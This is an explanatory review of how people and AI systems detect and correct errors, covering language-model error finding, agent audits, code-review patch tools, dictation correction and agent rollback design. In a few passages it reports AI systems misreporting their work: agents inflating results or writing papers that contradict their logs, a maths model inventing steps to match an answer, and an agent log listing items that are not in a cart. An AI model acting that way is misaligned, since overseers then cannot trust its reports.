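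An arrangement that saves time can still leave more errors. In the invented office, with 5% of items wrong, having a person point out errors for AI to repair left slightly more errors than having people do both, because the AI made more correct items wrong. Nobody checked the AI's rewrites, though. A check would close the gap if it caught about 40% of the items the AI had made wrong, but that may be a lot to expect from someone who already believed those items were wrong before the AI changed them.

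### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested error detection and error correction separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of shuffled objects. For four of the five kinds, at least three people with no special expertise marked the first mistaken step in each piece, and they agreed almost perfectly.

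The best language model, GPT-4, did much worse. It gave the right location, or correctly answered that there was no mistake, in at most 52.87% of cases overall. Its performance depended heavily on the puzzle and the instructions. When Tyen and colleagues asked it to reason about each step before judging that step, it scored 91% on shuffled objects but only 10% on logical deduction. Asking about every step also led it to report more mistakes in correct reasoning, probably because each question gave it another chance to do so.

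To test repair separately, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the benefit of the true location, using a procedure called backtracking:

1. PaLM 2 writes its reasoning at temperature 0, a setting that removes the randomness from its choice of words.
2. The researchers look up the first mistaken step. If there is none, they keep the answer.
3. They delete that step and everything after it, then have PaLM 2 write up to eight new versions of the step at temperature 1, which adds randomness.
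4. They choose a version that differs from the original step.
5. PaLM 2 continues from the new step at temperature 0 until it reaches a new answer.

The table shows how often this changed the final answer. The last column is a comparison in which the researchers picked the location at random.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired, random location |
|---|---|---|---|
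| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets in the right order | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% |

PaLM 2 made 1.7 to 3.5 times as many repairs when it was given the true location of the mistake. But the paper's title overstates the model's ability to correct errors, since PaLM 2 left more than half of the wrong answers wrong in every puzzle. The two halves of the experiment also used different models, with GPT-4 scoring best at finding mistakes and PaLM 2 making all the repairs.

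Whether backtracking helps overall depends on how often the model was originally right. Tyen and colleagues illustrate this with the shuffled objects task. If half of the original answers are right, the model keeps 93.3% of them and repairs 43.9% of the wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 50% to 68.6%. If 99% are right, there is almost nothing to repair and accuracy falls to 92.8%. By the same arithmetic, backtracking raises accuracy only if fewer than about 87% of the original answers are right.

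If a person read only the final answers and objected only to wrong ones, accuracy in the 99% case would rise slightly, to about 99.4%, instead of falling. Backtracking changes a right answer only if the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. In one word-sorting example, PaLM 2 left "hypochlorite" out of an intermediate list but put it back in the final answer, which was correct, so this person would not have triggered a rewrite. The spoiling rate is also very uncertain, because the 6.7% for shuffled objects comes from only three of 45 right answers.

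PaLM 2 also wasn't told that it had made a mistake; it received its own reasoning up to that point and tried again. A person's complaint can explain the fault, which should help, but the faulty work usually stays in the conversation. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that redirecting an agent partway through a task did not get it back on track, so the developer stopped it, changed the instructions and started again. Like backtracking, this removes the faulty work before the next attempt.

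### Newer models and their own mistakes

Later models still had trouble finding mistakes in solutions to problems they could solve themselves. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models wrong solutions to maths problems and asked for the first mistaken step. The best model found it in 55% of school-level solutions and 43% of more advanced ones. When the models also received a correct solution, the best scores rose to 64% and 50%. A model's ability to solve a problem had little to do with its ability to locate the mistake in someone else's attempt.

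A correct solution was of limited use when its method differed from the student's, so Srivatsa and colleagues had the models rewrite it to follow the student's method, changing only what was necessary. This raised one model's score on the advanced problems, that of Llama 3.1 405B, from 40% to 48%. Every student solution contained a mistake, so the experiment tested whether models could locate a mistake, not whether they would notice there was one.

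These models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what systems can do at the end of 2026. Agents now catch many errors during long tasks, as in the X-ray experiments that Luthra and colleagues audited. But Luthra and colleagues also cite two studies from October 2026 that found weaknesses in self-checking. Kim and colleagues found that most papers written by leading AI agents reported results that did not match the work logs, partly because the agents checked themselves too leniently. Zhong and colleagues found that agents inflated their results when they could score their own work, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data. An outside detector is therefore still useful, although it need not be a person.

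### One scientist and a team of agents

The X-ray audit shows what a person can contribute when agents do nearly all the repairs. The scientist instructed a lead agent, which assigned specialist agents to run the instrument, analyse data, choose the next measurement and write up results. Luthra and colleagues traced 392 corrections across the three experiments.

| Participant | Errors introduced | Errors caught | Repairs credited |
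|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 | 1 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 176 | 74 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 159 | 70 |

The scientist caught about one in seven errors, and about one in five of those caught by someone other than the participant who made them. The only repair credited to the scientist was to the program that connected the agents to the instrument. Another 146 errors needed only a clarification. In 89 cases, a participant reported the error and its repair in the same message, and these repairs aren't credited to anyone in the tally.

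The scientist often noticed a symptom rather than the underlying error. In one case, the measurements had drifted towards the wrong kind of crystal structure, and the agents traced this to a bias in how the software chose where to measure. In another, an orientation value looked odd, and the lead agent found that the software had used the wrong image when filling in earlier data. In both cases, the agents located the error as well as correcting it.

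It also took little of the scientist's time. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. When agents carried out one of the scientist's decisions in code, they typically made the first edit within three or four minutes. These times cover new requests as well as corrections, and they do not include any work after the first edit.

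The scientist made 20% of the catches in the first experiment, 9% in the second and 18% in the third. In the second experiment, the lead agent could keep only a fifth as much text in its working memory and had to summarise earlier material 21 times. The specialists then corrected many of its statements about their own programs. A person may have little to add when the errors concern facts that another agent already has.

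The audit cannot measure what share of the errors anyone caught, because the log includes only errors that somebody caught. It also does not show that the agents were better at repairs than the scientist would have been, because the agents' role was to write the code and the scientist had little reason to.

### Review comments that a model turns into code

Software companies have tried this division of work on a much larger scale. Before a programmer's change goes into the company's code, a colleague reviews it and leaves comments, which the programmer would normally address by hand. At Google and Meta, a model suggests edits based on the comments. The reviewer detects the error and the model corrects it, but the programmer decides whether to accept the repair.

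*Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) reported that Google's engineers dealt with 7.5% of all review comments by applying an edit from the model. Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML* reported that this share had doubled between the trial version and the full launch, and its *AI in software engineering at Google* reported that the share later passed 8%. Frömmgen and colleagues projected savings of hundreds of thousands of engineer hours a year, but this projection is not a comparison of engineers with and without the tool.

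*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) describes two randomised trials at Meta in late 2024, in which some engineers saw patches (suggested edits) from GPT-4o and others saw none. In the first trial, both the reviewer and the author could see the patch below the review comment. With patches shown, changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at them.

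Interviews and usage data suggested that the slowdown occurred because reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches that the model generated from their comments. In the second trial, Meta collapsed the patch on the reviewer's screen but left it visible to the author. The slowdown disappeared, and authors applied patches for 10.5% of actionable comments (those that a classifier judged to need a code change), compared with 10.7% before.

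| Effect of showing patches | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time in review | +5.5% | +0.4% |
| Time reviewers spent looking | +6.7% | +1.2% |
| Time from publication to closure | +3.0% | +0.3% |

Only the first two figures for the first trial are statistically significant. The second trial shows that Meta could offer the patches without a large delay, but there is no sign that they sped up the whole process, which was the tool's purpose. Authors applied a patch for only about one actionable comment in ten, so any time saved may have been too small to detect. The change also removed the routine check by the person who knew best what the comment meant. Maddila and colleagues did not measure whether more misunderstandings got through.

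Meta then replaced GPT-4o with its own Llama models, trained on pairs of review comments and the edits engineers had made in response. The best model's output exactly matched the engineer's edit for 68% of the 206 comments in a test set. In use, code authors applied its patches for 19.75% of actionable comments. This rate was probably lower partly because the test set contained only clear comments with accurate edits, while everyday comments are messier. Other likely causes are that Meta didn't show authors every patch and didn't count patches that authors had reworked before using them.

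Authors applied only 29% of the patches they saw, although each had passed automated checks or received a reviewer's approval. A patch can pass every test without doing what the reviewer asked, and an author may apply a patch that doesn't fully deal with the comment. Google's 7.5% and Meta's 19.75% are not directly comparable, because Google's figure is a share of all comments and Meta's is a share of actionable ones.

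### Editing by hand instead

People often repair AI output themselves even when they could ask for a new version. *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) examined journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students in Sydney recorded how they used AI in their coursework. The students reported 172 interventions, and the researchers could tell what the student had done in 149 of them.

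| Response | Interventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the output | 76 | 51% |
| Revised the prompt | 42 | 28% |
| Asked for clarification | 20 | 13% |
| Rejected the output | 11 | 7% |

In 74% of interventions, students described output that didn't suit the task, for example because it was too generic or ignored the limits of the project. They described incorrect output in only 17%. One student, who was designing a workflow for a medical device, got a generic answer and gave the AI more information about the device in response.

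Students may have edited by hand partly to avoid explaining the project to a chatbot. The course emphasised requirements and design over programming, and a student who knows what is wrong with a user story (a short description of what a user needs) can often change it faster than they can write that explanation. But students made most edits and most revised prompts for the same reason, to make the output fit the project, so the kind of problem alone doesn't explain which they chose. Shakiba and Chaffey did not compare how long editing and revising prompts took or which produced better work.

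The journals also have a large gap, because students had to describe an intervention only when they rated an output as flawed, and they rated 82% of outputs as perfect. They may have edited some of those outputs too, or missed real errors in them.

Several experienced developers said they found it hard to put what they wanted into words, especially when the code had to handle many conditions. When an agent kept misunderstanding a plan, one developer wrote the few crucial lines of code and left the rest to the agent. A partial repair like this takes longer than pointing out the error but leaves less room for misunderstanding.

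### How repairs fail

Many complaints do not contain enough information for a repair. When Meta prepared its first training data, experts examined about 5,000 pairs of comments and edits. They kept a pair only if the comment called for a code change, gave a clear instruction and led to an edit that dealt with it. About 40% of the pairs failed at least one of these tests, even though the comments came from professional reviewers writing to colleagues. A model given a vague comment may write a plausible edit for a problem that the reviewer did not have in mind.

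Even when a person's complaint is clear, an AI system can repair only the symptom. Srivatsa and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve maths problems, to correct a student's wrong solution, and gave it a correct solution as well. The model often left the original mistake in place and added false steps later so that the final answer matched the correct one. In one case, it could solve the mistaken step when it worked on the problem alone.

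The same thing could happen in the benefits office. If a caseworker tells an AI system only that a benefit should be $40 lower, the system could change a deduction to reach that figure and leave the wrong wage in the file. The scientist in the X-ray experiments also reported symptoms, but the agents could investigate the cause, and the next plot would show whether the problem was gone.

Some repairs fix only the example in the complaint. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, describes a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The first change only reformats the code. After the second, the function rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, so someone who tests only −3 would think the problem was fixed. A third change moves the check into another function and correctly rejects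 zero too, but a later edit to that function lets zero through again. The lines that the reviewer commented on have not changed since the repair, so nothing draws attention to the returning fault.

Responsibility for checking a repair is often unclear. In the X-ray experiments, 246 of the corrections required a change, and in 12 of these cases no one reported that it had been made. The audit counted a repair when a participant reported it, which is weaker evidence than testing the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers who treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct, although a test using −3 would pass while the function still accepted zero.

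Code review software can add to the confusion by marking a comment as outdated when the lines below it change. Alenezi simulated a team treating this as proof of repair, using 441 faults in invented histories of small Python programs. In 73% of the cases where the fault was still present, the rule counted it as resolved. This percentage depends on how Alenezi built the histories, so it is weak evidence of how often real teams make the mistake.

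Alenezi instead turns each complaint into tests and saves them with a list of the code they depend on. If any of that code changes, the tests run again. With tests written from the review comments alone, this method wrongly counted 13% of the remaining faults as resolved and detected 88% of those that came back. It gave the same results as running every test after every change, with 34% fewer test runs. It missed faults mostly because the tests were weak, so the reviewer in the example would still have to say that zero is wrong too.

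## Interfaces for correcting automated systems

The interface largely determines how long it takes to correct an automated system's mistakes. A fast system that is usually right can still take more time to use than a slower, more accurate one if its mistakes take a long time to fix.

### The time a correction takes

Let *a* be the time a system needs to produce an item, *v* the time a person needs to check it and *b* the time it takes to correct a wrong one. If a share *p* of items are wrong, the average time per finished item is:

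*a* + *v* + *pb*

Suppose an office can choose between two systems for filling in forms. The faster one takes 2 seconds per entry and gets 15% of entries wrong. The slower one takes 10 seconds and gets 5% wrong. Checking an entry takes 20 seconds and correcting one takes two minutes.

| System | Producing | Checking | Correcting (average) | Total per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 s | 20 s | 18 s | 40 s |
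| Careful | 10 s | 20 s | 6 s | 36 s |

Including corrections, the fast system takes 4 seconds longer per entry. It would take less time overall if a correction took less than 80 seconds, so a better correction screen could make it the better choice.

The formula assumes that the checker finds every error. If the checker finds only half of them, the totals fall to 31 seconds for the fast system and 33 for the careful one. The fast system now takes less time, but it leaves 7.5% of entries wrong, compared with 2.5% for the careful one. An office that timed its staff but never audited the finished forms would probably buy the fast system by mistake.

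### Dictation software

Much of the early evidence on correction time comes from dictation. *Speech Error Correction* (Larson and Mowatt, 2003) describes a 1999 test of three commercial systems by Karat and colleagues. People who copied a text by keyboard produced 32.5 correct words a minute, compared with 13.6 for new users of dictation and 25.1 for people with long practice. The last figure is based on only four people, all of them researchers.

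In the same study, 32% of corrections dealt with problems that an earlier correction had created. Halverson and colleagues looked at the errors more closely and found that people most often tried to fix a word by saying it again, which worked only 47% of the time. Many said the word three or four times before trying something else. The software also sometimes typed a spoken editing command into the text, which left the user with two errors instead of one.

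In Larson and Mowatt's test, 12 people dictated a paragraph of about 90 words in 53 seconds and then spent an average of 544 seconds correcting it. That average overstates the usual correction time, because the researchers deliberately used a poor microphone and included a voice-command method that took 17 minutes. But even with the fastest method, an on-screen keyboard, correction took about six times as long as dictation.

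*Multimodal error correction for speech user interfaces* (Suhm, Myers and Waibel, 2001) compared methods of correcting speech recognition errors. Fifteen people read newspaper sentences aloud to a system that recognised about 75% of the words, then tapped the wrong words on a touch screen and corrected them. In every condition, they could also pick from a list of alternatives. They corrected 6.6 words a minute with a keyboard and mouse, and 4.8 with a choice of speech, spelling aloud and handwriting. When they had to respeak the words, they corrected only 2.7 a minute.

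The researchers' model explains the differences. Each attempt includes time for the person to prepare and enter the word and for the computer to process it. If a share *c* of attempts succeed, a person needs 1/*c* attempts on average, so the time per corrected word is the time per attempt divided by *c*. The table applies this formula to estimates from nine of the participants.

| Method | Entering the word | Whole attempt | Attempts that succeed | Time per corrected word |
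|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respeaking | 1.3 s | 8.7 s | 36% | 24 s |
| Handwriting | 3.3 s | 7.8 s | 71% | 11 s |
| Spelling aloud | 2.3 s | 7.8 s | 80% | 10 s |
| Typing | 3.5 s | 6.1 s | 84% | 7 s |

Although speaking is the fastest way to enter a word, repeating the word aloud is the slowest way to correct it. The calculation behind this comparison underestimates how long respeaking takes, because it assumes that a second or third attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

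Speech recognition has improved greatly since then. In a comparison on smartphones under ideal conditions, people entered English text at 153 words a minute by speech and 52 by keyboard. Suhm and colleagues had predicted that respeaking would match a good typist's corrections once about 65% of attempts succeeded.

### Why repeating a word often fails

Repeating a word helps a human listener who was distracted or missed it in the noise. It is less likely to help a speech recogniser, which usually fails because the word doesn't fit its model of the language or of the speaker's voice, and it uses the same model on the second attempt.

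Researchers also suspected that people correcting a misrecognised word caused more errors by pronouncing it too carefully, since developers train recognisers on normal speech. Vertanen (2006) tested this in *Speech and Speech Recognition during Dictation Corrections*. Twenty-four people believed they were correcting a recogniser's mistakes, but the software was only recording them and displaying errors chosen in advance. They slowed down and over-articulated, but this made little difference when Vertanen ran the recordings through three real recognisers. Repeating a whole sentence produced about as many errors as before or fewer.

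Repeating a single word or short phrase caused more trouble, because a recogniser uses neighbouring words to choose between candidates that sound alike, and an isolated correction has none. When Suhm and colleagues had their recognisers take account of the words just before the error, the success rate of respeaking rose from 43% to 53%, and the rates for spelling and handwriting rose by 7 or 8 percentage points.

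Switching to another kind of input helps because the new recogniser makes different mistakes. For example, "two" and "too" sound the same but are spelled differently, so writing the word by hand can correct a speech recogniser's error. Similarly, a second detector is most useful when its misses have little correlation with those of the first.

Suhm and colleagues found that success also fell when people repeated a spelling or a handwritten word. This is probably partly because a word that has failed once is likely to be a hard one. Whatever the cause, users should switch methods after a failure, but at first they preferred respeaking and moved to spelling or handwriting only after respeaking had failed repeatedly. An interface could prompt them to switch sooner by opening the keyboard after the first failed repetition.

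### Five ways to share a correction

Writing and translation software divides the work in several ways.

| Design | Who finds the error | Who repairs it | What else the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrect with undo | Software | Software | Notice bad changes and reverse them |
| Underlining without a fix | Software | Person | Dismiss false flags |
| Suggestion list | Either | Software proposes, person chooses | Repair the word if the list lacks the right one |
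| Editing a finished machine translation | Person | Person | Make every change by hand |
| Interactive translation | Person | Person makes one change, software revises the rest | Reread the revised part |

Highlighting likely errors saves time only if people trust it enough to skip some of their own reading. Suhm and colleagues' system highlighted words it had recognised with low confidence. The highlighting correctly classified 89% of words as right or wrong, so a typical 19-word sentence still had about two misleading signals. People corrected 4.1 words a minute with the highlighting and 4.8 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a gain.

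A suggestion list saves time if it is quick to check and often contains the right answer. In the same experiment, looking at the list took about 5.6 seconds and typing the word took about 7.3. Opening the list first would have saved a typist time only if it contained the right word more than 77% of the time, but it did so 24% of the time. For someone who could only respeak the word, which took 24 seconds, opening the list first would have taken roughly as long on average as respeaking right away.

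People may like a list even if it often fails. In Larson and Mowatt's comparison, the list solved the problem only 38% of the time, yet participants gave it the highest average rating for enjoyment. Microsoft then made the list easier to open on its Tablet PC and gave dictation and commands separate buttons, so the software could no longer type a command into the text. Users of the new version stopped compounding their errors and chose from the list far more often. Since Microsoft changed several things at once, it is hard to say how much each one helped.

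The two translation designs differ in how much the translator has to correct by hand. Suppose a machine translates a letter to a customer into French and uses the informal "tu" throughout. A translator who edits the finished text has to change every pronoun and verb. In an interactive system, the translator changes the first "tu" to "vous" and the software rewrites everything that follows.

This is a great help when the errors have a common cause. If they don't, the software may replace good wording with bad, and the translator has to reread the new text to find out. Let *n* be the number of errors in the passage and *x* the number left in it after the software's revision. With *b* now the time for one edit and *v* the time to reread the passage, the interactive system is faster if:

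(*n* − 1 − *x*)*b* > *v*

If an edit takes 5 seconds and rereading takes 12, the software has to remove at least three more errors than it introduces.

### When software should act, ask or wait

Autocorrect changes a word without asking, which is convenient when it is right. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gives a rule for when this is justified. Let *q* be the chance that the user wants the change, *G* the gain from a wanted change and *W* the loss from an unwanted one. Acting is better than doing nothing if:

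*q* > *W* / (*G* + *W*)

If a good autocorrection saves 2 seconds and reversing a bad one takes 4, the software should make a correction only when it is more than 67% likely to be right. If undo takes 1 second, the threshold drops to 33%. Easy undo therefore justifies correcting at lower confidence, but only for changes that people notice. If one bad change in ten goes unnoticed and wastes a minute later, the average time lost per bad change rises to 6.9 seconds and the threshold to about 78%.

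Horvitz applied this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and helped schedule meetings. LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit, depending on how likely the user was to want help. If it could not work out the day of the meeting, it opened the calendar to the most likely week. Horvitz calls this "doing less" but doing it correctly. The user still had to choose the day, but didn't have to delete a wrong appointment first.

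In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) turned 168 recommendations from research and industry into 18 guidelines. They recommend that when a system is wrong, users should be able to dismiss its services easily and easily edit or recover from its results. They also recommend that a system that is unsure what the user wants should ask or offer something more limited. One of their examples is an autocomplete feature that usually shows three or four suggestions instead of completing the text itself.

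Forty-nine design practitioners tried the 18 guidelines on 20 products. Their judgements show that the guidelines are relevant and mostly clear, but not that following them leaves fewer errors or makes correction faster. Eight of the guidelines correspond to Horvitz's principles, so the agreement between the two lists is not independent evidence.

Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of a guidebook for designers, adds that a person who takes over from a failed system needs to know the situation, what to do next and how to do it. It also describes "background errors", which neither the user nor the system notices. An undo button doesn't help with these, and the guidebook recommends a separate quality assurance process to look for them.

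### Correcting an agent before it finishes

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it delivers anything, so a correction at the end can come too late. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that users often felt trapped in a poor course of action after their first prompt. It recommends letting users edit the agent's plan before it starts, and pause, stop or roll back the work once it has begun.

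Some products already let users edit an AI agent's plan, as *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) illustrates. But according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures, users still have few controls between handing over a task and shutting the agent down. Users who regained control generally did so outside the interface, for instance through an administrator, a second device or, in one case, the police. Because the paper's cases are all failures, they can't show how often the ordinary controls are enough.

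*Plover* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for supervising agents that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. The agent's plan stays on the screen while it works. A user who sees a mistake can edit the plan, write an instruction or draw on a screenshot, and the system revises only the remaining steps. An agent corrected through an ordinary prompt might restart the whole task and lose good work.

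Drawing on the screenshot instead of describing the error can also help. If there are five menus, "You picked the wrong menu" is ambiguous, but a circle around one shows which menu the user means. All six participants in an early study found drawing more precise than words for this kind of correction, though several weren't sure how their marks would affect the plan.

The researchers then gave an agent 38 difficult tasks, and it failed to complete 26 of them. When they reran those 26 with a person's help, 17 succeeded fully and six partly, with an average of about two interventions per task. *Task-State Governance* (2026) notes that the person was Plover's first author and that the result is an upper bound on what users could recover. Some of the tasks might also have succeeded on a second attempt without help.

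Another approach is to let the user inspect each step. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that works this way and a study in which 16 people compared it with an ordinary agent. The participants found errors that, according to the study, a review of the finished spreadsheet would not have revealed. Checking every step, including the correct ones, takes extra time. That time is easiest to justify when an early mistake would spoil everything that depends on it.

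An agent also has to make good use of the correction. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 165 web tasks and interrupted them about 60% of the way through with a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the original request, or withdrew a detail. After an added requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and the weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed about 23%. Most of the successes came within the first ten actions. When the message corrected a mistake, Opus also completed more than 50% of the tasks, whereas most models almost never succeeded without the message.

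These figures don't separate difficulty with the interruption from difficulty with the task, because agents in the comparison runs never received the corrected request. The models also date from 2025. The test was easier than many real corrections in one respect, since the messages never invalidated the agent's earlier work and it had nothing to undo.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Undo in a text editor restores the document exactly. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that an agent's actions are harder to reverse because software can always delete the latest part of the agent's context, the text it is working from, but can reverse only some of its effects on the world. In a benefits office, reading a pay stub changes nothing. Software can reverse a change to the wage field if it has kept the old value. The office can ask for a payment back, but the household may already have spent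 the money.

A designer has to prepare for undo before the agent acts. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* points out that undo works only if the operation preserved whatever is needed to reverse it, and an interface can't add that afterwards. *POLAR* (2026) presents a system that works out the steps for reversing an action and shows them to the user before the user approves the action.

Rolling back can also cause errors. If the office restores an agent to a checkpoint from before it paid a household, the agent's records no longer show the payment, so it may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems that address this. ACRFence keeps a log of irreversible effects and checks it after a restoration. Planarian records a compensating action for each remote change, such as a cancellation for a booking, and carries these out during the rollback. Both can still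 fail, ACRFence if it doesn't identify an effect as irreversible and Planarian if a compensating action doesn't exist or doesn't work.

Rollback mechanisms are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found one of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

A repair can also change something else by mistake. After an edit, the software in *Task-State Governance* therefore checks that the target has changed as intended and that certain protected facts have stayed the same. It reads the current values of both from the application instead of relying on the agent's account. After a wage correction, for example, such a check could confirm that the household still has the same number of members.

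### Whether one correction should change future behaviour

An agent that forgets everything in a rollback may make the same mistake again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) proposes restoring the earlier state but keeping the general lesson from the failed attempt. The method has to separate these lessons from statements about the state, such as "the form has been submitted", which a rollback makes false.

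Learning from corrections can save people from fixing the same error repeatedly. Horvitz recommends it, as do Amershi and colleagues, who also advise designers to adapt a system cautiously and show users how their actions will affect its later behaviour. Google PAIR gives the example of a music app that keeps recommending an artist's songs after a single search for that artist.

A single correction is often ambiguous. If a person changes a pay stub entry from $1,045 to $1,450, the change does not show whether the system should also read other pay stubs differently. A system that would have to guess should change only that entry or ask the person.

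Learning from patterns across many corrections is safer. Suhm and colleagues adjusted their recognisers to favour words they had often got wrong. Success rose from 80% to 84% for spelling and from 75% to 78% for handwriting, but stayed at 53% for respeaking.

People also make mistaken corrections. In the invented office, when 5% of items are wrong and people both detect and correct errors, staff correct 20 items in 1,000 and spoil about one. If each change affects only its own item, the corrections do much more good than harm. But if the system turns every change into a rule, the one mistaken change could spoil hundreds of later entries. They would all be wrong in the same way, so a reviewer who compared them with each other would see nothing odd.

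The system could wait until two people have made the same correction. If about 1 in 21 corrections is mistaken and people err independently, the chance that a matching pair is mistaken is at most about 1 in 400. Waiting protects much less against a misunderstanding that people share, such as treating take-home pay as the right figure.

Learning from corrections also doesn't reduce errors that nobody notices. If reviewers regularly catch jumbled digits but miss wrong household members, the system will get better only at digits, and people may take its falling correction rate as a sign that it has improved overall. An audit of a random sample of entries would show whether it has.

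A cautious system would correct the entry at once, then ask whether to apply the same change elsewhere and list the records it would affect. The question needs clear wording, because even the people who tested an early version of Amershi and colleagues' guidelines confused correcting one result with changing a general setting. The system should also record what each learned rule has done. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every effect outside the system to the stored records that justified it. If a rule about pay stubs later proves wrong, the office can find the payments that relied on it without reopening every case.

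## What the detector can see and must tell the corrector

A good interface makes correction quick, but somebody has to notice the error first. A detector can notice an error only if the error changes something the detector sees, and the corrector can use only the part of the detector's knowledge that reaches them.

### Errors that leave no trace

If an applicant for food assistance never declares a second job, their file looks exactly like that of someone with only one job. Any rule a reviewer uses to flag files will flag both kinds equally often, so the hit rate for undeclared jobs equals the false alarm rate. Changing the threshold changes both rates equally, and a flag does not change the odds of an undeclared job. A reviewer can catch a mistyped wage by checking a pay stub, but needs another source, such as payroll records, to find the undeclared job.

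Two parties can also see different records of the same work. The scientist at the synchrotron noticed on a plot that the measurement points had the wrong spacing. The agents' files probably contained the same positions, but nothing had prompted an agent to compare them with the setting.

A person who reads an agent's log sees only what the agent recorded. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps. One participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two.

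Assumptions are even easier to miss than false log entries. Participants also asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay less. Only two participants noticed this, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

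### An alarm, a location, a reason and a fix

A detector can send the corrector four kinds of message, each more specific than the one before: an alarm, the location of the error, the reason for it, and a proposed fix. Information theory lets us compare these messages in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, and picking one of *n* equally likely options takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits.

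If a share *p* of files are wrong, a yes-or-no alarm can convey at most this many bits per file on average:

−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.05, this maximum is 0.29 bits, and only a perfect alarm reaches it. With the invented office's rates, the AI detector's flags convey about 0.12 bits per file and the person's about 0.08.

Naming the wrong entry among 24 equally likely ones takes 4.6 bits, and so does naming the faulty step in an agent's 24-step task. A perfect alarm conveys 4.3 bits when it sounds, nearly as much as the location. Comparing the 4.6 bits with the 0.29 would be misleading, because the 0.29 is an average over all files, including the 95% where the alarm stays silent, as expected.

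The next table shows all four messages for one wrong file, in which the caseworker has entered a monthly wage of $1,045 instead of $1,450. For simplicity, suppose the right wage could be any other four-digit number of dollars.

| Message | Example | Possibilities before and after | Bits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | This file is wrong | 1 file in 20 is wrong; now this one is | 4.3 |
| Location | The wage is wrong | 24 entries; now 1 | 4.6 |
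| Reason | Somebody jumbled the digits | 8,999 other wages; now 17 | 9.0 |
| Proposed fix | The wage is $1,450 | 17 wages; now 1 | 4.1 |

The reason adds the most here because the digits 1, 0, 4 and 5 have only 17 other arrangements that don't start with zero. A vaguer reason, such as "somebody made a typing error", would add much less.

Bits measure how far a message narrows the possibilities, which can be very different from how much work it saves. A caseworker who knows that the wage is wrong and has the pay stub can read off the right figure in seconds, so the detector doesn't need to send the last 13 bits. Without the stub, an alarm and a location leave the caseworker with almost 9,000 candidates. A designer should therefore identify what the corrector can easily look up and have the detector supply the rest. In the earlier experiment, giving PaLM 2 only the error's location helped it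 repair more answers, although it still had to work out the right step itself.

### When "wrong" is enough

An alarm is sometimes enough to correct an error. If there are only two options and one is wrong, the other must be right. With *n* equally likely options, a reliable alarm that rules one out leaves the corrector log<sub>2</sub>(*n* − 1) bits of information to find, which is zero when *n* is 2.

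*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto et al., 2017) describes a system built on this principle. A person wearing an electrode cap watched a robot choose between two objects. A light had shown the person which object was correct, and the robot picked that one 70% of the time. The robot first moved its arm sideways, which revealed its choice. Seeing a mistake produces a characteristic electrical response in the brain, called an error-related potential, usually within half a second. The system recorded 0.8 seconds of brain activity, took up to 30 milliseconds to classify it, and sent the robot a single bit, which meant either keep going or switch to the other object.

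The robot's correction success rate and damage rate were both 100%, because switching makes every wrong choice right and every right choice wrong. In the earlier notation, switching therefore helps only if *ph* > (1 − *p*)*f*. If 30% of choices are wrong, the hit rate must be more than 2.3 times the false alarm rate.

The signal was too noisy for that. When the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards, with more data than the live system had, their classifier led to the right object 64% of the time. A robot that ignored the person would have been right 70% of the time. The classifier fell short partly because the researchers had set the threshold to favour catching errors over avoiding false alarms. They reasoned that a missed error could injure someone. The results come from only four people.

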